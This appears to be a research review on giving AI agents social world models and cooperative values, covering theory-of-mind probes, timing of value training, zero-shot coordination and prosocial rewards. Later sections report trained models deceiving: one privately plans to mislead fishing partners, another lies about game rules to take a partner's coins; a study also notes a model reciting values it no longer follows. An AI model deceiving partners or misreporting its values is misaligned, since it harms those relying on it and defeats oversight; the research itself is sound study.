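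In the 2026 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues trace care for others to a different source from the rest of social understanding. In humans, they write, care and reliable adherence to ethical constraints depend on the systems that sense and regulate the body, and on the empathy and attachment those systems support. Current AI systems have nothing comparable. Pezzulo and Levin also treat care as a separate dimension. They characterise an agent by the reach of its goals, memory and predictions, and by its "radius of care", the range of others that its goals take in. An agent can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, they say. So even biologists sympathetic to the social route give reason to doubt that social experience alone would make a machine kind. It may also need something that does the job of these innate drives.

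Pezzulo and colleagues ask whether developers can add social skill and human values near the end of training, or whether these have to shape the core of the system from the beginning. They leave the question open. Evidence from children covers only one order of learning, because no child has ever learned the whole of written culture before meeting people.

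## Where to start: a blank network or a pretrained language model

Children interact with people for years before they read about them, but AI developers can choose which comes first. They can start with a blank network, whose connections have random initial strengths and which learns only from what happens in training. Or they can start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict the next word across a large share of what people have written.

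A blank network comes closest to the organisms that Pezzulo and colleagues describe. If other agents are present from its first step, it can learn about doors at the same time as it learns about the robots that come through them, so it never has a model of a world without others. But it starts with no knowledge of doors, queues or promises, and has to learn everything by trial and error.

A pretrained language model has never interacted with anyone, but its training text is full of people who bargain, lie, apologise and misunderstand each other. A model can predict such text better if it tracks what each person knows. The model learned passively, so the usual criticisms of passive training apply, but its representations are at least partly social.

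### What language models represent about beliefs

In psychologists' classic test of theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others), a girl named Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and another girl, Anne, moves it to a box. Anyone who says Sally will look in the box when she returns has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

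Language models learn some ability to track what others believe from text alone. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested Olmo2 models saved at different points in pretraining and found that larger models answered false-belief questions more accurately. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 models from five families. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, larger models were also more sensitive to what a character could know.

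A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so researchers have examined models' internal activity. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of two small language models while the models processed false-belief stories. The activity seemed to represent what the character believed separately from what an all-knowing reader would believe.

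Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced the computation itself. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 1,920 attention heads, the small units that carry information from one word to another. They ran the model on pairs of matched stories. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before it moves to Juniper Lane. In the other, she sees it move. They then copied the output of a single head from one run into the other and measured how far the answer shifted:

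score = (gap after the copy) − (gap before the copy)

The gap is the model's raw score for the answer that the copied information should produce, minus its raw score for the originally correct answer. A head with a high score carries information that the answer depends on.

One group of attention heads, in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, tracked whether Alice's belief had diverged from reality, and another, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the place name. But the divergence heads played the same role in tasks that involved no beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model is asked what the photograph shows. Another has no story, only Python code in which a variable either keeps a copy of an old list or follows the changes to it. The heads' scores for beliefs, photographs and code correlated at 0.76 to 0.87. When Sahin and colleagues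 shifted 22 of the divergence heads towards the pattern for an outdated photograph, the model's answers about beliefs changed slightly more than when they used the pattern for an outdated belief.

The model therefore seems to track beliefs with a general mechanism for detecting that a representation is out of date. The human brain appears more specialised, since one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The model's mechanism may be roughly a machine version of Heyes's general-purpose learning.

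In a limited sense, this is already a social world model, because the system represents Alice's belief and uses it to predict where she will go. The limits are hard to judge from these stories, which involve one relevant belief and two places. The model might represent only that something is out of date, without connecting this to Alice. Sahin and colleagues suggest testing the model on stories in which Alice and Bob believe different things.

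Language models do worse on harder tests. Sahin and colleagues cite a program that varies who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things in a story, and searches for versions that a model gets wrong. On these stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Both models date from 2024, and adults also make mistakes on some altered versions of the test. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's later model o3 scored 99.8% on a standard set of stories. But on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave while the others keep talking, o3 answered every question correctly for only 55% of the conversations.

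Models may also report a belief correctly but fail to act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the ability to report a belief literal theory of mind, and the ability to act on it functional theory of mind. A robot with only the literal kind could say that another robot is about to come through a door and still drive into the doorway. Sahin and colleagues point to Decrypto, a communication game in which players must consider what their teammates and opponents know. Language models did worse at it than both people and simple programs that compare the meanings of words.

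### Writing down what everyone knows

One remedy leaves the language model as it is and makes it keep a record. Zhou and colleagues have a model convert a narrative into a sequence of entries, each with the state of the world at one moment, what each agent observes or thinks, and what each agent does. The marble story might become:

| Moment | State | Sally observes or thinks | Anne observes or thinks | Action |
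|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marble in the basket | The whole state | The whole state | Sally leaves |
| 2 | Marble in the basket, Sally outside | Nothing | The whole state | Anne moves the marble to the box |
| 3 | Marble in the box, Sally back | "The marble is in the basket" | The whole state | Sally goes to look for it |

A model then receives the record together with the original story and answers questions. Zhou and colleagues tried this with seven models on five benchmarks, and the record improved scores in 30 of the 35 combinations. The largest average gain was on FANToM, where the share of conversations with every answer right rose from 39% to 50%. OpenAI's o1 rose from 42% to 62%.

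Three of the five failures were on HiToM, which tests reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. The strongest model, o3, got slightly worse on two benchmarks where it already scored above 90%. On a privacy test, where the model has to summarise a meeting without revealing secrets to outsiders, the record helped only four of the seven models. Two very small versions of Qwen3 improved by only one or two percentage points, while two larger ones improved by 13 or 14. The method seems to suit models that are capable enough to use a record but don't reliably keep one themselves.

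The benefit comes more from the record's content than its format, since a bulleted list worked about as well as structured data. The models best at writing records were not always the best at answering questions. On one benchmark, records by the weaker o3-mini raised o1's accuracy from 84% to 94%, a larger gain than o1's own records gave. But some of the gain may reflect human help. For some benchmarks, people wrote into the instructions for the record a rule that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere, and answering questions about a false-belief story depends largely on that rule.

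Zhou and colleagues propose Foresee and Act, a method for using such records in a live exchange. The agent drafts an action, a second model predicts the next social state, including how the other party might interpret the draft, and the agent revises it. They tested the method on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of role-played conversations in which each party has a private goal and an evaluator scores from 0 to 10 how far the agent achieved its goal. Most pairings of agent and predictor scored higher with the method, by up to 18%, but some scored about the same or lower. Llama 4 did not always benefit from predictions that helped other agents.

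Scores rose in both cooperative and competitive scenarios, and rose more in competitive ones. Foresee and Act prompts the agent to revise its action to better achieve its own goal. This improves the agent's estimate of p, the probability of what the other will do, but gives the agent no reason to raise w, the weight on the other's welfare.

The predictor is also just another language model answering a prompt. Zhou and colleagues do not estimate a transition model from experience. If the partner does something unexpected, it is added to the record but may not affect the next prediction. The robot at the doorway, by contrast, changed its estimate by a definite amount after each step it saw.

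### Learning from the interactions themselves

*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) uses similar records to update the language model itself. Each record contains the setting, observations, estimated mental states, actions and dialogue. The model first works through social tasks with simulated characters, such as agreeing on a team lunch or settling a dispute over a birthday budget. Software then turns the transcripts into examples of better and worse choices, discards those whose scores it can't trace to solid evidence, and updates the model with the rest. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Luo trains the choice of action separately from its wording, because a model can choose the right action but phrase it rudely, or speak politely without making progress on the task.

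After this training, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters passed 29 of 45 test episodes (64%), up from 17 (38%). Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger commercial model, passed 27 (60%), so the trained model led by only two episodes. The improvement over the untrained model is probably more than luck, but all the episodes come from eight scenarios, and Luo presents the benchmark as material for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks.

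Luo also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Models trained on actions and wording together, or with a looser filter on evidence, completed none of their sub-goals. The untrained model completed 44%, so these variants of the training must have damaged it. These results show that the training is fragile, but they are weak evidence about which social information the model needs.

Both methods work in text, where an agent moves through a doorway when a sentence says it does. Zhang and colleagues object to separating social simulation from physical simulation. They argue that language-based social simulators leave out how physical surroundings limit what people can do, and that physical simulators leave out why people act. A traffic model, for example, needs the drivers' stress as well as accurate vehicles and the road they drive on. They want a single world model in which physical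 and social predictions continuously inform each other.

Their paper is a proposal and doesn't include a trained system to compare with separate ones. It also describes serious obstacles, including a shortage of data that records physical events and people's mental states together. A robot at the doorway needs to know both whether the other robot intends to go and whether two robots fit, but it could get this knowledge from two components that exchange predictions. The divergence heads suggest that a language model may already use some of the same machinery for beliefs and ordinary facts, although only for facts in text.

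### Does it matter when a model learns its values?

Pezzulo and colleagues left open when human values form. Researchers can rerun the training of a small language model in a different order, which they can't do with a childhood. The experiments so far vary when a model learns from certain text, but the model doesn't interact with anyone during training.

In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 124 million parameters. Software scored each sentence of the training text for offensiveness and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

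Models that saw the markers only towards the end of training remained more offensive. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports a similar pattern when testers tried to provoke bad answers. But the late models had markers for only 1.6 billion or 330 million of their 3.3 billion training tokens (words or fragments of words), so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting later from the effect of seeing less marked text.

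In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the descriptions of AI in the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They added invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced temptations, such as avoiding shutdown, and behaved well. They then asked each model which of two actions it would take as an AI assistant. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Adding stories of AI systems that behaved badly raised it to 51%.

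In this experiment, adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and took about a tenth as much added text. After identical post-training (the later stages that turn a model into an assistant), 15.2% of choices were misaligned in models that read the examples late, compared with 13.2% in models that read them throughout. However, the questions were short, and the added text covered the scenarios behind most of them.

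The effect of timing can also depend on the test. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that began receiving safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Until then, the models saw only harmless text. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the safest model. With a method that steers away from text the model flags as harmful, starting at 0% was best. An early start also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity. As in the 2023 experiment, however, models that started earlier also received more safety material.

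In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled for the amount of training data. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the future assistant, and had a language model comment on about 10% of the training documents from the assistant's point of view. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining and others only in its final stage. Both groups received the same comments, documents and post-training.

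The early models followed the constitution more closely. They also made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had never targeted, and ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late models ranked learning and creativity highest. The early models' advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 19 at 3 billion, though the larger model was also trained on five times as much text. Late comments protected models from jailbreaks (prompts designed to extract harmful answers) at least as well as early ones.

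This is the best evidence that models absorb values more deeply when they learn them early. It conflicts somewhat with Tice and colleagues' finding that their larger models hardly benefited from an early start. Perhaps late text can teach a model how to answer familiar questions, while early text does more to shape how it judges new ones. This explanation needs a direct test, because the two experiments also used different material, stories about AI in one and first-person comments in the other. Much of the benefit of learning values early disappeared when the post-training conversations did not match the character in the comments.

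*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) shows how easily later training can override values that a model learned near the end of pretraining. The models in the study assigned trading ships to routes, either by the rules of a fictional charter or for maximum profit. One model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. The researchers then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two motives called for different choices, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

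Changing 164 of those examples (2%) to favour profit cut this to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and said it preferred following rules to making money. A builder who adds interaction late can't rely on such statements to show that the values have survived. Baines and colleagues did not include the charter from the start of pretraining, so their experiment doesn't show whether values taught earlier would have held up better.

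### Descriptions of people as a source of disposition

Text can also affect how a model treats others by describing what others are like. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) took Qwen3-32B after its normal training and trained separate copies on four sets of about 12,000 documents. The sets described the same everyday uses of AI assistants, such as helping a researcher survey a field, but differed in the motive they gave most users: helping others, exploiting others, legitimate self-interest, or finishing the task.

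The copies then played a trust game. The model starts with $10 and may send some of it to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return part of it. If the other returns an average of r dollars for each dollar sent, sending is worthwhile when

r − 1 + w(3 − r) > 0

A selfish agent (w = 0) sends money only if r is above 1, and an agent that expects nothing back (r = 0) sends money only if w is above 1/3. A small transfer can therefore mean either that the agent expects little back or that it doesn't care about the other player.

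The model trained on exploitative users, which Kumar and colleagues call antisocial, predicted smaller returns than the prosocial model did and sent less to people. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, it sent $0.08 on average. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, although a person still received whatever the device did not give back. The formula predicts equal transfers if r and w are the same in both cases. The model must either have predicted that a person would return less than the record suggested, or have held money back to avoid rewarding an exploiter.

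In a variant where the other player can't return anything, r is zero, so giving depends on w. The prosocial model gave more on average to users of AI assistants, but the antisocial model's giving varied so much between training runs that this is weak evidence of a change in values.

A fishing game gives stronger evidence. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully. Groups of five reference agents, which are copies of the original model, kept the fishery going for the full 12 months in all five runs. When one antisocial agent replaced a reference agent, none of the 15 groups lasted the year, and the average was 3.7 months.

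Reading about exploitative people had apparently taught the antisocial agent to behave like them as well as to distrust them. Distrust could explain some overfishing, because an agent that expects others to overfish has a selfish reason to take fish while it can. But this agent kept overfishing after seeing the others take their fair share, and in every run it privately planned to mislead them. In one run, it chose to exceed an agreed limit by an amount that "can be easily explained away".

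Prosocial descriptions did not have the opposite effect. Groups with a single prosocial agent lasted the year in 14 of 15 runs, but groups made up entirely of prosocial agents did so in only 6 of 15, worse than the original model. The extra training sometimes made models fail to follow the game's response format, which may explain part of the difference. The prosocial model also did not judge people carefully, sending an average of $4.30 to a person with the same record of ten exploitative exchanges.

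Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations. Removing descriptions of how the AI assistants behaved had little effect on the fishery's collapse. Training on some of Tice and colleagues' stories about misbehaving AI produced different beliefs about people, and 5 of 15 mixed groups survived. Documents about exploitative users shifted the model's stated beliefs even when they made up only 1% of the added training text. A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, showed many of the same effects, but even its reference groups often exhausted the lake.

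Because the experiment began with a fully trained model, it can't show whether the same documents would have had a deeper effect during pretraining. It shows that a builder who starts from a language model also inherits its view of people. When Kumar and colleagues asked leading commercial models why people use AI, each attributed the largest share of use to legitimate self-interest. A blank network has no expectations about people and will form them from the partners it trains with.

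## Choosing partners and settings that teach general cooperation

If an untrained network's first partners shape its predictions about everyone else, its builder has to choose them carefully. The choice is easiest to study in tasks where all agents share one reward, because no agent can gain at another's expense, leaving only the problem of coordination. The usual test is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without further training. Researchers often test this through cross-play, in which they train several agents separately by the same method and then pair them up.

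### Private conventions

Agents that train in self-play, with copies of themselves, tend to fail this test. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, use a small grid game to show why. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid that contains two green squares. Every step costs them 1 point, and they gain 3 points for each step on which they occupy different green squares. A perfect pair takes three steps to get into position and then earns 2 points a step for the remaining 97. As a fraction of 200, its score is

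(2 × 97 − 3) / 200 = 0.955

Red can take the upper square and blue the lower one, or the other way round. Self-play settles on one of these conventions and then stops exploring, because an agent loses points if it abandons the convention while its partner keeps to it. The two conventions are equally good, so a stranger can't work out from the rules which one an agent has learned. If two agents with opposite conventions meet and stick to them, they both go to the same square, lose a point every step and finish on −0.5. If training is equally likely to produce either convention, strangers will clash half the time and average about 0.23.

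Self-play works better in games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each copy keeps looking for weaknesses in the other, so both keep meeting new situations. In a cooperative game, the copies stop meeting new situations once they agree on how to play.

### Two ways to add variety

Suppose S(π1, π2, m) is the average score when policies π1 and π2 play together in setting m. Ordinary self-play trains a policy π to maximise S(π, π, m) in a single setting. A builder can vary either the partner or the setting.

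Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, change the partner. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains a group of agents separately in self-play and saves copies of each at several points along the way, so that the group includes beginners as well as experts. It then freezes them all and trains a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole group, P:

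J = average of S(π, πi, m) over partners πi in P

In a cooking game, the resulting agents scored higher with new artificial partners and with people than self-play agents did. They also outscored agents that had trained with a model that imitated human players.

Jha and colleagues change the setting instead. In Cross-Environment Cooperation, the agent still trains only with itself, but each episode takes place in a setting drawn at random from a large collection, M:

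J = average of S(π, π, m) over settings m in M

In the grid game, the researchers moved the green squares and the starting positions from episode to episode, and left the original arrangement out of training. When tested on that arrangement with partners from other training runs, the agents scored 0.931, close to the perfect score of 0.955. Each step of delay lowers a pair's score by 3 points, so the shortfall equals a delay of one to two steps in a 100-step game. Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained on the original arrangement, scored lower on it and failed when the squares moved.

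Practice with a copy of itself prepares an agent for strangers, probably because a rule such as "red goes up" is useless once the squares can be anywhere. The agent has to learn a rule that refers to the squares and to its partner. It also needs a memory, since agents trained this way without one never achieved a positive score.

However, varied settings don't always get rid of private conventions. Jha and colleagues made a version of the game with two pairs of squares, which gave the agents four equally good ways to succeed. Cross-Environment Cooperation scored only 0.404 with strangers on the arrangement that the other methods had trained on. That was better than population training (0.251) or self-play (0.083), but well below its score in the simpler game.

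### Billions of kitchens

In Overcooked, one of the most popular tests of zero-shot coordination, two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. Researchers have traditionally used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates new kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five kitchens and places onions, plates, pots and delivery points at random, with at least one of each within reach. It may then rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees. The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 solvable kitchens, and it discards any whose contents are in the same places as in a test kitchen. The agents therefore see the test kitchens' walls during training, but never with the same arrangement of contents.

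Every method got 3 billion steps of training. One method, E3T, is a strong version of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. Agents trained by E3T, Fictitious Co-Play or ordinary self-play practised separately in each of the five original kitchens. Agents trained on varied kitchens still did better on average in those five when paired with partners from other training runs. In 100 newly generated kitchens, E3T and Fictitious Co-Play scored zero every time.

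Cross-play between agents trained by the same method can be misleading, because the agents might all learn the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. To check for this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. Agents trained on varied kitchens did about as well with these partners as agents from population training.

Training the agents for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen made them better in that kitchen but worse in new ones. A household robot fine-tuned for one home might likewise lose some of its ability to work in others.

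### What people scored and what they liked

The human study had 80 participants, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens. They played a round of 200 steps with each type of agent and then rated it on seven questions.

With human partners, E3T scored highest. Cross-Environment Cooperation came second, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary self-play, even though the other three methods had all trained in the test kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation also had the fewest collisions with people.

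Participants rated Cross-Environment Cooperation's agents above E3T's, finding them the most enjoyable, the least frustrating and the best at adapting to them. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents may have scored less because they adapted to people who were playing badly and spent time getting out of the way. The study therefore provides stronger evidence about how pleasant the agents are to work with than about how much they get done.

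### Combining both kinds of variety

Jha and colleagues varied partners and settings together by training E3T agents in generated kitchens with a partner that acted at random half the time. In the five original kitchens, these agents averaged 28 points with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with varied kitchens alone averaged 131. The noisy partner made an already difficult training problem harder, and the researchers thought that larger networks and longer training might be necessary.

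In November 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got the combination to work. Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, several agents train separately in self-play across generated kitchens, and the researchers save versions from early, middle and late in training. In the second, they freeze this population, P, and train a new agent with it, again across many kitchens:

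J = average of S(π, πi, m) over settings m in M and partners πi in P

The new agent also has to predict the next state of the kitchen from its memory of the episode and its own action. This predictor is much like the averaging model in the doorway example, with a memory added. It doesn't take the partner's action as an input, but the next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict well without learning about its partner. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues removed the predictor, the agent did clearly worse with strangers.

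They first tested the method in a foraging game, where two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. They held out some goal locations and some partners to test each kind of novelty separately. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed whenever the goals were in new places. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new places well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as Cross Environment Co-Play. As in the grid game with four solutions, training across settings left agents with conventions that strangers didn't share.

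In Overcooked, the combined method had the best average score with strangers, both in the five original kitchens and in 100 generated ones, although it had not trained in any of them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues then had 73 people each play one round with each of six types of agent in one of two kitchens. Scores were significantly higher with the combined method's agents than with any of the other five types. In questionnaires, people rated its agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

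The comparison did not include E3T, which had earned the highest scores with people in the earlier study, so it is unclear whether E3T or the combined method scores higher with people. The combined method also takes about seven times as much training as Cross-Environment Cooperation, because the final agent and the six agents that supplied its partners each trained for 3 billion steps.

The variety of the partners doesn't explain the method's success. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population behaved in the same situations, on a scale where zero means they behaved identically. Their population scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's, while a rival method designed to produce diverse partners scored 0.43. What the partners have practised and where the new agent meets them may matter more than how much they differ.

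### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

An agent can fail with a stranger even when their conventions don't clash. If the stranger leaves a plate on an unusual counter, an agent that has never seen a plate there may get stuck. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difficulty with strangers comes from such unfamiliar situations. They let separately trained agents play together, recorded the situations that arose, and started further self-play from them. The agents never trained with each other, so they couldn't develop a shared convention, but they saw the kinds of situations that strangers create.

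| Kitchen | Self-play: with a copy | Self-play: with a stranger | Extra situations: with a copy | Extra situations: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In these three kitchens, the extra situations removed much of the gap between copies and strangers. The other two original kitchens had hardly any gap to begin with. Most failures in the original game therefore seem to come from unfamiliar situations. This is a simpler explanation for part of the success of generated kitchens, since an agent that has worked in millions of them has seen plates almost everywhere.

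Gessler and colleagues then built harder kitchens, in which some information is hidden and the cooks have to signal to each other or work out a convention as they play. Training on extra situations was not enough there. In one such kitchen, self-play agents scored 194 with a copy of themselves and −30 with a stranger. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 23 with a stranger.

Language models have since done far better, without training partners in the usual sense. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a game and asked each to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. Each model could test its program only against a copy of itself. In the kitchen where self-play scored −30 with unfamiliar partners, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 218 with programs from separate runs of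 the same model. In each of the six kitchens, at least one of the four models beat every earlier method. Programs by different companies' models were also compatible with each other.

Two runs of one model share all of its training, which may lead them to the same "obvious" solution. Memory of the game is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens but still outperformed the earlier methods. Chirra and colleagues also tested the approach in Hanabi, a card game that depends on hints. When they gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use, the resulting programs did better with a bot that follows those conventions than existing methods did.

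A builder who starts with a strong language model may need less variety in training partners, at least for games with short written rules. The model seems to have already learned from text some of what a network trained from scratch learns by practicing in thousands of kitchens. It is less clear whether this would carry over to a robot, whose partners are harder to describe in a page of rules.

### Looking for the partner inside the agent

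An agent may work well with an unfamiliar partner without having a model of that partner. Researchers can look for such a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact about the partner from the agent's internal activity.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agents received only the shared reward, and their design included nothing specifically for modelling partners. They could choose which of the two jobs to give their partner.

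At the start of an episode, probes could not predict the partner's speed from the agent's internal activity. They became more accurate as the agent saw more of the partner, even when it had not trained with that partner. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the agent's internal activity shifted to match, and the agent gave the new partner the other job.

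When agents had no say in their partner's job, their activity contained much less information about the partner's speed. It contained even less than the activity of agents that had trained with only one partner but could assign the jobs. Training with different partners was not enough to make these agents represent their partners well, because knowing how the partners differed also had to be useful.

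Zhang, Liang and colleagues found something similar in an agent trained by Cross Environment Co-Play. Using a probe, they could identify whether its partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the probe grew more accurate as the episode went on. The agent also used this kind of information. In one situation, it could add its onion to a nearby pot that would still need another, or walk to a pot that needed only one more. It tended to use the nearby pot when its partner was skilled, apparently counting on the partner to fill it, but more often finished the other pot itself when its partner was a beginner. When people played, the same probe roughly indicated how much experience of the game they had reported.

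The probe found no information about partners' skill in an agent trained only by Cross-Environment Cooperation. That agent had always played with an equally skilled copy of itself, so tracking skill would have been of little use. It may have represented other things about its partners, but it evidently did not need to estimate their skill to cooperate successfully with strangers.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the agent relies on it. A stronger test is to remove the information and see how the agent's behavior changes. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, ran this test on pairs of agents that had to press their buttons within two steps of each other. When the researchers hid the partner's position, the agents succeeded much less often. Hiding it made no difference to agents whose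 rewards did not depend on a partner.

Jiang and colleagues also switched off individual units in the agents' networks. Some units were most active when an agent was near its button but its partner was still far away. Without these "hold" units, agents pressed too early and missed more often. Others were active when both agents were close, and without these "proceed" units the number of presses fell by 73%. Switching off the same number of random units had little effect.

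In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) found that as two agents learned to interact, parts of their internal activity began to vary together. Disrupting those parts greatly reduced the agents' social actions.

The removal experiments show that some trained agents depend on information about their partners. But the information Jiang and colleagues identified is the partner's location, which the agents could see. The probing results come closer to a social world model because they concern the partner's skill and speed, which are hidden, though neither is a goal or a belief. None of these studies tested whether an agent could represent a partner's mistaken belief.

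### Did the agents learn norms?

Jha and colleagues conclude from the agents' behaviour that varied settings teach "general norms" for cooperation. The agents rarely bumped into people, and in one kitchen they spent time near both pots and both onion piles, while self-play agents tended to follow a fixed route past one pot. The researchers present the norm of avoiding collisions as a hypothesis.

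The agents could also get stuck in people's paths less often because they have seen more situations, without having learned a norm. Nor are varied kitchens necessary for this improvement, since *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports fewer collisions with people after training with varied, imperfect partners. To show that the agents follow a norm, researchers would have to find what represents it inside the network, remove it, and check that the agents stop being polite across many kitchens but still cook as well. No one has done this yet, so the claim that the agents learn general norms is still an inference from their behaviour.

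### When helping a partner is helping oneself

Even a proven norm of this kind would say little about whether an agent cares for its partner. If both agents receive the same reward, R, the formula for prosocial preferences becomes

u = R + w × R = (1 + w)R

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. So when partners share a reward, a selfish agent (w = 0), an agent that values its partner's reward as much as its own (w = 1), and even a mildly spiteful agent (w = −0.5) will make the same choices. Training on a shared reward therefore doesn't favor any of these values of w, and success in the task doesn't show which one an agent has.

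The robots at the doorway show how misleading this can be. With separate scores and no evidence about the other robot, the first robot waited only if w was above 2/3. If both robots received the sum of the two scores, going would be worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and waiting would be worth 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, so a completely selfish robot would wait.

The same applies to the agents that people enjoyed working with. When these agents lost time by stepping aside, both they and their partners lost points, and they were not rewarded for a partner's enjoyment. They learned a social skill, but their training did not include the rewards that would determine how they use it when a partner gains at their expense. Variety among co-players also matters when interests conflict, but an agent can then use what it learns about others to exploit them.

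## Choosing what the agents are rewarded for

Language models seem likely to cooperate when interests conflict, because they start with many of the habits of the people who wrote their training text. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether those habits survive further training. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each play against itself and rewarding each player only for its own score, as is usual in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

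The models played three games, each over several rounds. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would not simply recall text about it from their training. Another was Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each player states how many items it wants, and if they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.

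Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages, then each demands a share of the coins. If both tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins, each averages 50 a round, because each wins half the time. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

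Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started with better scores than greedy players get but lost this advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before their scores fell, while Llama and Gemma started with poor scores and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models honestly told each other their hands but still demanded all the coins.

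Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain while the larger one lost. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along. A single run against GPT-5 nano went much the same way. The small model had learned through interaction what its partner would believe, and it used that to take the partner's coins.

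### Rewarding an agent for what others gain

The most direct remedy is to include the other agent's payoff, with weight w, in each agent's reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* did this in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Pairs of agents contributed more as the weight on an agent's own reward was lowered from 0.9 to 0.1.

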